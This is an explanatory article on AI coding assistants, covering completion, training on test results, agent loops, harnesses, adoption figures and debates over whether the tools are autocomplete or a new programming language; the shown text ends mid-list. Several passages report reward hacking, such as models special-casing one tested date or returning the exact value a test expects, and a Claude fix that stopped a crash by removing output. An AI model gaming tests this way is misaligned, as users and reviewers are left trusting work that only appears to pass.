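# AI coding assistants as advanced autocomplete or as a new way of building software

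## How AI coding tools work, from code completion to agents

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to help write software. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that produces its output one short piece at a time. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, appeared in 2021 and suggested the next line or so while a programmer typed. As of December 2026, the leading tools can take a request in plain English, change many files, run the program, and use the error messages to keep fixing it until it works, with very little human typing.

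People who use and study AI coding tools disagree about what they are. Some see very good autocomplete. Others see a higher-level programming language whose source text is English, and others a new way of building software, in which people commission and inspect programs they have not written. The disagreement matters to anyone whose wages or prescriptions depend on software. If the tool only completes code as a programmer writes it, a person has seen and approved each line of a payroll program. If it builds the program from a request, perhaps nobody has, and confidence in the payslip must rest on something else, such as tests or the firm that answers for mistakes. Alberto Chierici, in Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, argues that once software is quick to generate, an organisation is limited by its ability to check the result and take responsibility for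 it.

### Finishing the line

Suppose that a small library keeps track of its loans with a short program in the language Python. Books go out for one month. One function (a named piece of a program that does a single job) works out when a book is due:

```python
def due_date(borrowed: date):
    return date(borrowed.year, borrowed.month + 1, borrowed.day)
```

The function adds one to the month of the loan date and leaves the day and year unchanged, so a book lent on 5 March is due on 5 April. For a loan on 5 December, the month becomes thirteen, so the program stops with an error and the librarian cannot lend the book.

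Code completion, the editor feature that proposes the next characters or lines for the programmer to accept or reject, is much older than language models. Microsoft brought its version, IntelliSense, into a mainstream product in 1996. In classic code completion, the editor analyses the program to find the names in it and what each belongs to, then lists the names that fit at the cursor. Because the first line above labels `borrowed` as a date, typing `borrowed.` brings up `year`, `month`, `day` and a few more. Every entry is valid, but the list doesn't show the programmer that adding one to the month gives 13 in December.

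A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often only part of a word. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the first Copilot. Because code is full of indentation, OpenAI added tokens for runs of blank space, which reduced the number of tokens needed for a piece of code by about 30%. For training, OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, or project folders, on the code-hosting site GitHub, and had 159 gigabytes after filtering.

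During training on such a collection, the model receives a stretch of code and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Codex went through 100 billion tokens in this way. To write code, the tool picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This training doesn't check whether the code works. Most published code more or less does, so code that resembles it often works too, but the model is also trained to reproduce common programming mistakes.

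Programmers spend much of their time in the middle of a file, where the text after the cursor matters as much as the text before it. A model with ordinary left-to-right training cannot take the later text into account. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) addressed this by rearranging half of the training documents. They cut each one at random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the back, put marker tokens at the joins, and trained the model to predict the next token as before. The model learns to predict the middle from the text on both sides, estimating P(middle | beginning, end) instead of P(middle | beginning). In models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), this did not reduce ordinary left-to-right ability. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length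 Prediction* (2024) reports that the method became common practice in code models, but argues that next-token training alone does not teach a model to plan far enough ahead to connect with the text after the gap.

The library programmer hears about the crash, finds the function, puts the cursor above the `return` line and types `if borrowed.month == 12:`. The assistant proposes `return date(borrowed.year + 1, 1, borrowed.day)`. The code below the cursor already handles the other months, so the proposal only needs to handle December. The programmer reads it, presses Tab and tests a December loan.

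The programmer has made nearly all the decisions here: that there was a fault, where it was, what condition to test for, whether to accept the suggestion, and when to stop. The model supplied one line. The code still doesn't handle 31 January, for which the function will try to build 31 February, and the library will run into this bug in a few weeks.

### Rewarding code that passes its tests

A completion tool proposes a line without running it. Chen and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much accuracy this loses. They wrote 164 small programming problems, each with a set of unit tests, which run a piece of a program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They then drew answers from a version of Codex that had extra training on correct stand-alone functions. A single answer passed all the tests on 37.7% of the problems. When they drew a hundred answers per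 problem and picked the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, the figure rose to 44.5%. Yet at least one of the hundred answers was right on 77.5% of the problems, and anyone able to run the tests could have found it. Chen and colleagues noted that an autocomplete tool has no such tests available and can show the user only one suggestion. The scores are now out of date, but the gap between 44.5% and 77.5% explains much of what developers of these tools did next.

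A program's test suite is the collection of automatic checks it must pass. The library's test suite might contain one test that 5 March leads to 5 April and another that 5 December 2026 leads to 5 January 2027. A test suite is one kind of oracle, which is anything that can determine whether a program's output is right. An older, working version of the program is another kind.

Test suites changed how developers train models. After next-token training, they now put the model through a further stage in which it attempts programming tasks and earns a reward for code that works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the procedure out as a cycle:

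1. Draw a task that comes with tests.
2. Let the model attempt it.
3. Run the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where bad code can do no harm.
4. Compute the reward, r = tests passed / total tests.
5. Adjust the model so that the choices behind well-rewarded attempts become more probable, and go back to the start with a fresh task.

If the suite for `due_date` has four tests, for loans on 5 March, 5 December, 31 January and 31 March, the repair that the programmer accepted above passes the first two and scores 0.5. A version that also handles short months passes all four and scores 1. Unlike in next-token training, the model does not have to reproduce what a programmer once wrote, because any text that passes the tests will do.

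*CodeMidas* (2026) traces the idea back at least to CodeRL in 2022, and the large laboratories have since adopted it. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, for example, used a compiler and test cases to produce feedback on practice problems, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training on whole repositories usually involves a stricter check, in which the trainers run a test that failed on the old code and should pass on the model's finished code. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models that learned from this kind of feedback.

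*The Hitchhiker's Guide* counts it as an advantage of test suites that nobody can fool them, assuming the tests are good. If the only December test uses 5 December 2026, a function with a special line that returns 5 January 2027 for that one date earns the full reward but fails for 6 December. Researchers use the term reward hacking for satisfying the check on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Incomplete tests can also miss ordinary mistakes. *CodeMidas* points to EvalPlus, a 2023 project whose larger test suites exposed faulty programs that the original tests had passed, and to later work that found wrong repairs among those that a standard benchmark had accepted. Test results are also a coarse signal, as *SWE-RM* observes, because two attempts with the same result earn the same reward even if one is much cleaner.

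### The agent loop

The other change is that the model can now run in a loop while the tool is in use. A language model run this way is called a coding agent, and it can read files, edit them, run commands and tests, and continue until it judges the task done. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model still produces only tokens, but some of them form a request for a tool, such as one to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the output to the record of the conversation. It then sends the entire record back to the model, which uses it to produce the next tokens.

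Here is the library's bug again, this time with an agent.

1. The programmer types a request: lending a book in December crashes the program, please fix it. That settles the goal. It leaves everything else open, including what should happen at the end of January.
2. The harness puts its makers' standing instructions and a list of tools in front of the request and calls the model. The makers and the programmer have determined beforehand which tools exist and which actions need a person's permission.
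3. The model requests a search for the code that computes due dates, then the file that contains it. It chooses where to look.
4. The model writes a test for a loan on 5 December and requests a run. The test fails with an error about month thirteen, which confirms the fault. The model chose the test.
5. The model edits the function. It chooses the repair, and the programmer has not seen it yet.
6. The model requests a run of the whole test suite, and everything passes. It may stop here. If it goes on to try 31 January, it meets another error and a question that nobody at the library has answered: is the book due on 28 February, or a few days into March? Many programs take the last day of the shorter month, and the model will probably do likewise. It has then made a lending rule.
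7. The model produces a summary in place of another tool request, and the loop ends. The model has determined that the work is finished, unless the harness cut it off at a limit on time or cost.
8. The agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for review before anyone merges it into the program. A colleague reads the changes and approves them or sends them back. This is code review, the reading and approval of a proposed change by someone other than its author, and the reviewer has the last word.

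Ben Sghaier and colleagues show a real session that goes roughly like this: an agent receives a failing test, runs it to confirm the failure, reads the relevant files, applies an edit and repeats until all the tests pass.

In this second version, the person chose the goal, set the permissions and decided whether to accept the outcome, while the tool did most of the work in between. People differ in how thoroughly they review the result. *Agentic Programming* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, uses the term only for work in which people still care about the code and often review it in detail. It distinguishes this from vibe coding, in which people accept the result without looking at the code.

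The loop has the same weakness as the training. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent repaired programs using tests written by another. Without tests, the repairing agent solved 61.2% of the tasks. This fell to 57.3% with tests from a weak test-writer and rose to 65.3% with tests from a stronger model. Training both agents for their separate jobs raised it to 72.6%. Wrong tests seem to be worse than none because the agent will change a correct program to fit them. If step 4 had produced a test in which a book lent on 5 December was due on 5 December of the next year, the agent would have tried to make the program pass it.

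### What the harness adds

A language model on its own cannot open a file. The harness supplies the tools, the instructions, the memory of what has happened so far, the sandbox and the limits. It also manages the context, the text the model receives at each turn. The record of what has happened grows with every step, so the harness has to select from it and compress it.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) surveys designs that differ considerably in how much they leave to the model. SWE-agent provides purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing, while mini-SWE-agent, a simpler version, gives the model only a plain command line. RepairAgent restricts which tools the model can use at each stage of a repair. Agentless gets competitive results without an open loop. It finds the fault, repairs it and validates the repair in an order that people set in advance, whereas the library's agent worked out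 its own order.

It is unclear how much the harness affects results. The interface made a large difference early on: *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) far exceeded the best earlier results from models that could not interact with a computer. The benefit of later refinements is less certain. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 repair tasks with the same model. They found no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly double the tokens and tool calls. This test covered only one harness and a small set of tasks, so it could have missed a modest gain. Still, when users complain that "the model" has got worse after an update, the cause may be the harness. The five harnesses in the study had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and updates can install automatically.

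### From Copilot to Claude Code and Codex

GitHub announced Copilot as a preview on 29 June 2021 and began selling it by subscription in June 2022. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, programmers began describing problems to it and pasting its answers into their editors. A year later, Copilot had its own chat window, which ran on GPT-4. Programmers could use chat to ask for a whole function or an explanation, but they still had to copy code between the chat and the editor and run it themselves.

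Research agents that could run code themselves appeared in 2024, including SWE-agent in May. Commercial products followed in 2025. In February, Anthropic released Claude Code, which works from the command line, and GitHub added an "agent mode" to Copilot. In May, GitHub added an agent that takes an assigned task and returns a pull request, and OpenAI launched an agent that runs each task in its own sandbox on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI named it Codex, the same name as its 2021 model. Chierici dates the shift to production work to November 2025, when developers found that Claude Code with the new Claude Opus 4.5 model could build usable systems fairly reliably. According to Gradient Institute, the best models solved about a third of a standard set of 500 real repair tasks in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later.

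The older forms did not go away. Lau and Guo (2025) compared 90 assistants from 2021 to 2025, 58 of them commercial products and 32 academic prototypes. Tools for professional engineers, such as Claude Code, sit in the editor or the command line and may run code without asking. Tools for designers, such as Lovable, work in a web browser and can start from a picture of the finished screen. Some of the academic prototypes deliberately slow students down so that they think before they accept anything. Copilot now includes completion, chat and agents, so you can't tell much about how someone works from the fact that they use it.

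### Use in late 2026

Nearly all professional programmers now seem to use agents, though surveys differ on how many. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 people in late April by the question-and-answer site for programmers, found that only 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% the year before. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it set quotas by region and reweighted its answers, and its figure is probably the better guide to people who program for a living.

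Longer trends need to be read with more care. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using any AI tool in their work rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The question changed in 2026, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and are not a random sample.

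The ranking of the tools has turned over within a year. These are JetBrains' figures for the share of professional developers who use each at work:

| Tool | Earlier | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year before) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

People use the tools more conservatively than these numbers might suggest. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. In the April poll, 60% blocked agents from making changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely unattended. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said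 they trust the output when they can easily verify it, and about 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Most of these users can read the code if they want to. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex's weekly users at more than 5 million in June. About a fifth were office workers and other non-developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Some of these non-developers were building small tools that they would once have needed an engineer to build.

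## The case for calling them advanced autocomplete

People who call coding assistants "autocomplete" usually mean it as a put-down, and they are making at least one of three claims. The mechanism claim is that the model only predicts text, so writing a whole program is the same operation as finishing a line. The role claim is that the tool only suggests code and a person decides what to do with it. The novelty claim is that the model recombines code it has seen and cannot produce anything new.

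If the library lets its agent change the lending program without asking anyone, the role claim is false of that agent, but the mechanism claim is still true because the model inside it predicts tokens. The mechanism claim also doesn't rule out that a model could produce an algorithm nobody had thought of by predicting tokens.

Critics often hold more than one of the claims at once. The best-known academic version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), covers both mechanism and novelty. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they usually combine, with no reference to meaning.

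### The tool proposes and a person decides

The claim about roles fits the first Copilot exactly, since no suggestion entered the program until the programmer accepted it. The programmer Obie Fernandez, whom Willison (2025) quotes, thinks this kind of completion leaves people "fully in the driver's seat" about the code. He prefers agents, though, because they take over the typing and leave the judgement to the programmer.

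Other programmers extend the claim to agents. Hackaday's *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* finds it fair to compare assistants with the automation that editors have had for decades. It argues that a junior developer will admit to not knowing something and ask, but an assistant won't, so the person has to write the tests and review everything. *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, a software engineer's essay from the time of GPT-5, calls the models power tools that need "a firm hand and a watchful eye". Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that engineers who leave the understanding of a program to an AI no longer own the program in any useful sense, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Peter Naur.

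The Hackaday evidence is weak. The writer tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and concluded that an assistant's output is as likely to be right as completely wrong. But the same article reports benchmark scores of 72% for that model and almost 84% for the best one. Some agents, including Claude Code, can also now stop and ask the programmer a question.

A bigger problem is that these writers mostly describe what a careful person should do. How people actually work depends on their settings and their patience. Stack Overflow's April poll found that many respondents did not make agents wait for approval.

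Approval also means less as the proposal gets longer. In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why*, a programmer with more than two decades of experience offers a rough personal scale of effort: 3 for writing code, 6 for thinking it through, and 10 for reading somebody else's. Reading a one-line suggestion takes almost no effort, but when the suggestion is two thousand lines, the tool has done the easiest part of the work and left the person with the hardest. Someone who then approves it without reading makes the decision in name only. Even Ewerlöf accepts that people needn't read the code in some cases, including proofs of concept and software made for personal use, a category Ewerlöf says is growing.

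The role claim describes how a person uses a coding assistant. It is true of some uses of nearly every assistant but not all, and its proponents would like it to be true more often.

### The argument from mechanism

The mechanism argument is an attempt to show that checking is not optional, because of what a language model is. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers* contains a nearly complete version:

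1. The model emits tokens that are likely, given the request and the text so far.
2. Likely code is typical code, which may or may not be correct.
3. So the model's output is only a suggestion until somebody has checked it.

The essay's example is the request "build me a login page". Many different login pages would satisfy it, and the model produces a common one. Asking for a blue button still leaves the shade open, and asking for a second check after the password leaves open whether it is a text message, a fingerprint or a hardware key. Each added detail narrows the range of programs that fit, and the model makes the usual choice for whatever the person hasn't specified. The programmer calls the result "an average of what the code might look like".

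It is true that the model emits likely tokens, give or take some deliberate randomness in the choice. But that says little until one knows what made them likely. After training on published code alone, a likely continuation is roughly a common one. Training on test results changes this. Take the library's `due_date` function again and suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model writes the version that fixes only December nine times out of ten, and the version that also copes with short months once in ten. The trainers let it attempt the task ten times and score the attempts on the four tests from the previous section. Nine attempts score 0.5 and one scores 1, so the average is 0.55. In a common form of this training, the adjustment to each attempt is proportional to its score minus the average:

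- for each of the nine, 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so the model becomes slightly less likely to write them;
- for the tenth, 1 − 0.55 = +0.45, so it becomes a good deal more likely.

After enough rounds, the rare version becomes the likely one. The model still emits likely tokens, but these are no longer simply the ones common in published code. The agent loop also changes which tokens are likely, because it adds the output of the last test run to the context. Once that context includes an error about month thirteen, a fix is the likely continuation.

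The premise that likely code is typical but not necessarily correct described the early models well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the answer to which Codex assigned the highest probability was often wrong even when another of its answers was correct. Training a model to pass tests makes its likely code more often correct, but only in the ways the tests check.

One complaint in *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem* fits badly with the premise that coding assistants are advanced autocomplete. When asked to fix a failing test, the models often changed the program to return the exact value the test expected and did nothing else. This is reward hacking, and it is a real fault, but the code it produces isn't typical. Few programmers publish a date function with a special line for 5 December 2026. A model would hardly ever learn to write such a line from published code, but it might learn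 to from training on test results.

### Whether the model represents what the code does

The second premise often rests on a further belief that a language model has learned what programs look like but nothing about what happens when they run, so any correct program it writes is a lucky imitation. Researchers have tested this belief directly.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a small model on programs in a toy language that steers a robot around a grid. Before each program, the model received a few examples of the grid at the start and at the end, but never the states in between. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover those in-between states, such as which way the robot was facing, from the model's internal numbers partway through a program. The probe became increasingly accurate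 as the model's training went on.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's internal numbers held only a copy of the commands, which the probe had learned to run. They changed what the commands meant, so that, for instance, a command to turn counted as a command to move. They then worked out the states that the same programs would pass through under the new meanings, and trained a fresh probe to recover those states. If the probe were running the commands itself, it should have done about as well with either set of meanings. It did clearly worse with the new ones, so the model had learned something of what the commands actually did from next-token prediction alone.

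Other results point the opposite way. Python allows a program to swap the names of two built-in functions, so that `len`, which normally measures length, prints text and `print` measures length. A programmer who notices the swap will use the names accordingly. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) found that language models mostly followed the usual pattern of the text rather than the changed meaning, and that some became more confident in the wrong continuation as they got bigger. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) asked models to work out what 800 short Python functions would return. GPT-4 got 81% right when it reasoned step by step, and Code Llama, a smaller open model, got 46%. Both scores are far too high to come from matching the look of code alone, but a Python interpreter would get every answer right.

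All of these models are small or old by now. Developers have since begun to train models on program execution. Meta's Code World Model, from 2025, learned partly from records of how the variables in Python programs change line by line. It is hard to say how much of a current agent's success depends on such inner representations and how much on running the code and reading the error, but the claim that models learn only the surface of code was already too strong in 2024.

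### Whether the output is only a suggestion

The conclusion of the mechanism argument doesn't follow, because a program's origin does not make it a suggestion. Lee (2026) makes a similar point in *Reasons to dislike AI coding*, telling people who regard code as art that customers pay for outcomes, and that a given program has the same outcomes however it was written. The library could run `due_date` on every day of the next century, about 36,500 cases, in well under a second. If all the answers are right, the function is right for that century, whether a person or a model wrote it.

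A program's origin is still useful evidence when nobody can check the outcome. Someone who has to trust a payroll program without seeing its code would reasonably want to know what sort of process produced it and how often that process goes wrong. But knowing that the process predicts tokens doesn't establish its error rate.

The login-page example contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on how the model works. The programmer borrows it from information theory. Nobody can pick out one program from many with less information than it takes to tell them apart. Conventions help, since "make it like the usual one" is a short way to say a lot. But where a program has to depart from convention, the missing details must come from somewhere. To test a century of due dates, the library must first know the right due date for a book lent on 31 January. No improvement in the model would reveal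 that date, because it depends on the library's lending policy, which nobody has written down. A human contractor given the same request wouldn't know it either, and a good one would ask the library.

### The novelty claim and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

*The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem* argues that the models are "incredibly sophisticated pattern interpolators", far from an engineer who can conceive something creatively. A case in October 2026 challenged this claim.

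3-SAT is the puzzle of deciding whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in the position named. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), who also uses switches to explain the puzzle in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, says it matters because engineers can translate many problems in chip design and scheduling into it. Trying every combination of positions always works, but each extra switch doubles the number of combinations. Ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

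Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 shortcut for 3-SAT that multiplies the work by about 1.618 for each extra switch instead of 2. With 100 switches, this reduces roughly 10³⁰ steps to 10²¹, which is still impractical. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is some constant c greater than zero such that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst puzzles with n switches. Other researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

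The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by its AI on 26 October, and Anthropic published another. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, sets out the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside constants and a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm needs

2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any constant c that one cares to name. Put another way, choose any growth per switch, even a hundredth of a percent, and on large enough puzzles the algorithm's work grows more slowly than that.

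According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both laboratories put their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Xu reports that Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and the outside experts produced a clearer one before publication.

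The result has no practical use at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is more than any computer could hold. The refutation also doesn't give faster methods for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. These limits don't affect the result's value as a test of novelty.

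The refutation disproves the novelty claim if that claim means a model can only reproduce solutions from its training data, because this solution was not in the data. Most writing on the subject for nearly thirty years took the hypothesis as a working assumption, so a system that merely continued the text in the most typical way would have produced text that assumed it too.

A looser version of the claim, that the model combined techniques people had already invented, has some merit. Cook quotes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali that "combines sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation". Sparsification, which breaks a puzzle with very many rules into puzzles with few, comes from Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves, with Francis Zane. Anthropic's paper has 92 references. Two laboratories' models also reached the result independently at about the same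 time, which suggests that the pieces were already available. But by this standard most results by human mathematicians are recombination too. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credited an earlier batch of AI proofs from OpenAI with "clever new ideas".

Fortnow holds a more careful version. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to foresee AI finding proofs by itself and has given up predicting what it will prove next. He still thinks that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. That position looked weaker within three weeks, when OpenAI released a proof that the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow with their size at an exponent of exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY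 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most struck that the AI could prove a lower bound, meaning a proof that no faster method can exist, because he had never expected this to be much easier than P versus NP. Fortnow has not changed his view, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), from 3 December, he warns new readers not to hold their breath.

The successes are also patchy. OpenAI's early October batch had solutions to 372 open problems, under 10% of those it had given to its AI, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). So the novelty claim is wrong as a general description of what language models can produce, though it may still hold for the very hardest problems.

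### Where nothing can check the answer

The best remaining argument for the autocomplete view is how the models get such results. Anthropic describes how an unreleased Claude model found an earlier result, on the Riemann zeta function. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. A staff member who is not a mathematician told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. A supporter of the autocomplete view can describe this process as generating a very large number of suggestions and reliably rejecting the bad ones.

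Mathematics in Lean is the ideal case, since the computer accepts or rejects a proof regardless of anyone's impression. Some software comes close. Paul Dix, a programmer quoted by Willison (2026), admires a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, with an older version in another language to compare against. Dix praises AI's ability to keep refining a complex program "until it just works", but sceptics care about his condition that people can build a system to verify the program and give proper direction.

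Cloudflare's attempt to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, shows how the condition can fail without anyone noticing. *Let's talk about LLMs*, by a professional programmer who doubts the larger claims for AI coding, describes the attempt. Next.js is well documented and has a large test suite, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it. Agents wrote the code, reviewed the pull requests and handled the review comments. Yet the first public release could not run the standard starter application and had security holes.

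A gap in the tests was part of the trouble. The team chose which features to rebuild and then brought over the tests for each one. The original suite tested what happens when a middleware file lacks a required part. Middleware is code that runs before a page loads, and it often decides whether a visitor may see it. The team did not bring that test over, because other tests appeared to cover middleware already. A security report on the rebuild concluded that AI can easily produce a system that only seems finished.

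Many of the things people want from software can't be completely tested. The programmer with the login page points out that "build a secure system" adds almost nothing to a request, because security depends on every line and on attacks that nobody has listed. It is even harder to test whether a program is the right one to build, and Fred Brooks argued in the 1980s that most of the difficulty of software lies in deciding what to build.

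The defensible version of the view is roughly that agents do very well where automatic checks can test their work, and elsewhere produce what is plausible. Because their training has rewarded work that passes inspection, the remaining faults are hard to see. A person, or some other check, has to decide whether to accept that work, much as the programmer once decided whether to press Tab.

Human programmers also do worse without tests, so this is a reason to call the tools autocomplete only if agents' work suffers more. To test that, researchers could give agents and experienced programmers the same loosely worded requests, with the same chance to ask questions and no test suite. They could then put the programs into use for a year, count the faults, and record how long reviewers took to find them. If the agents' programs had no more faults, and the faults took no longer to find, that would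 be strong evidence against the view. It would also be evidence against the view if agents regularly stopped to ask what the library wanted for 31 January, without asking the librarian about things any programmer would know. A proof by an agent that P does not equal NP would be weaker evidence, since Lean could check it.

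## The case for calling them a higher-level programming language

Programmers already rely on a lot of code that nobody has read. A processor runs machine code, which consists of numbers. The first programmers wrote those numbers themselves or used assembly language, which has a short word for each machine instruction. In the 1950s, programmers began using compilers, which translate more readable languages such as Fortran, and later C, into machine code. Python is even further from machine code. People who call coding assistants a higher-level language think the next step is under way, with English as the language and the agent as the compiler.

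Anil Dash makes this case in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026). Dash remembers older programmers who checked the assembly code their compilers produced, then learned to trust it and stopped looking. Dash suggests that the same may now be happening to all code. Teams working this way write specifications, mostly as plain text files, and give the agents enough context and spare attempts to succeed. They then test the result, partly by hand, and a named person is accountable for it. In *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* (2025), Martin Fowler expects a change about as large as the move from assembly to the first high-level languages, and thinks no later language has had that kind of effect.

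*Let's talk about LLMs* quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, by way of Brooks, as saying that "automatic programming" has always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. In the 1940s the phrase meant a program that punched the right holes in a paper tape when someone typed a short code, and later it meant Fortran. The essay uses the remark to argue that language models will bring limited gains, because the first high-level languages already brought the biggest ones. But the remark also supports Dash's argument. If programming languages have always turned descriptions into programs, English could be one more of them, provided that an agent treats English roughly as a compiler treats C.

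### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler translates a language with a defined meaning, preserves that meaning, and produces the same output every time for the same input. The security firm Trail of Bits argues in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that preserving meaning is the compiler's one job. It may rearrange a calculation to make it faster, but if the program then does something different, the compiler has a bug. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that one C compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly.

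Even this guarantee covers only what the language can express. Code that handles secrets such as passwords should take the same time to run whatever their values, because an attacker can learn about a secret from the delay. Most languages give the programmer no way to specify this requirement.

English instructions have no defined meaning of this kind. Trail of Bits gives the example "Add error handling to this function", which could mean catching errors, checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log.

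Trail of Bits ran a small test of whether models keep a program's meaning when they translate it. It asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number, and all three produced `return n + 1` in Python. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, because whole numbers in C have a largest value and those in Python don't. But the Python version gives the same answer wherever C defines one, which weakens the example. C doesn't define what happens when the number goes past the limit, so a C compiler may do anything there too. Agents come closest to compilers when they translate between programming languages, because the old program determines what the new one must do. They have already translated Bun, a large tool for running JavaScript, this way.

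A stronger case from Trail of Bits involves Vendetect, its tool for finding copied code, which crashed on one user's files. The user asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote it and submitted a pull request. The change stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the tests failed. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which Macs treat as the same name by default. Although this is one incident from 2025, and an agent that ran the existing tests would probably have noticed the problem, programmers would not accept a compiler that stopped a crash by removing the program's output.

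Fowler could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs", but the same request to an agent usually produces different code each time because the model picks tokens partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, a model update can change the result.

This random variation is a separate problem from the ambiguity of the request, though people often treat them as one. Suppose the library runs a model on its own computers with all the randomness off. The request "make books due one month after the loan" now produces the same function every time, with the same rule for 31 January, but nobody at the library has chosen that rule. Now suppose the library turns the randomness back on but adds to the request that a book is due on the last day of the next month if that month has no matching date. Ten runs may produce ten differently written functions, but all the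 correct ones give the same dates.

The random variation matters little, because the library can keep the Python file it has tested and run that same file every day. Compilers also produce different machine code after an upgrade, and hardly anyone minds, because the program still does the same thing. Ambiguity is the bigger problem for the comparison. Trail of Bits treats a bug and a misread request as the same thing, but they need different fixes. A due-date function that crashes in December is wrong on any reading of the request, and a better model will avoid that bug, but the library still has to supply the rule for 31 January.

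### Ten decisions about a login page

The login page from *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* is a good case for counting how much a request can leave open. Suppose the library types "build a login page for our members" and says nothing about these questions:

1. Do members log in with an email address, as opposed to a card number?
2. Do they need a password, as opposed to a code sent by email?
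3. Is there another check after that?
4. Does the account lock after several failed attempts?
5. Does the error message reveal whether the person is a member?
6. Do members stay logged in after closing the browser?
7. Can new members sign up on the page?
8. Can someone who has lost access get it back without visiting the library?
9. Does the library keep a record of every login?
10. Does a login on a new phone end the session on the old one?

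Each question has two answers, and any answer can go with any other, so the number of different programs that fit the request is 2 × 2 × ... × 2, ten times over:

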